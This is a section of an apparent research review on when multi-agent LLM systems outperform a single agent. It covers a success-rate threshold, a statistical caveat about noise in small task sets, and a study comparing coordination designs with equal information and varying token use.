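### When one agent is already good enough

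Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents rarely help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. On software repair and command-line work, this threshold correctly predicted whether coordination would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the version published in 2026, describes the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal law.

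Part of the pattern may come from noise. Each of those combinations used only 20 tasks, and the 95% intervals extended about 20 points either way. If the single agent scores too high by luck, the multi-agent system will seem to do worse by comparison, and if the single agent scores too low, the system will seem to do better. This would link high single-agent scores to smaller multi-agent gains even if coordination had no effect. The problem would disappear if the single-agent runs were repeated, with one set used to classify the tasks and another to measure the gain.

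Comparisons of divided work also have to give both systems the same information. If a team has a search tool that the single agent lacks, the tool may explain the whole gain. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) had five designs forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction-market questions, using the same model, tools, prompt template and limit on each output. They let total token use vary and reported it as a property of each design, since a design that passes its work through several stages has to reread more text. The design that used the most tokens used 3.6 times as many as a simple average of independent forecasts. After correction for multiple comparisons, no two designs differed significantly in forecasting performance.
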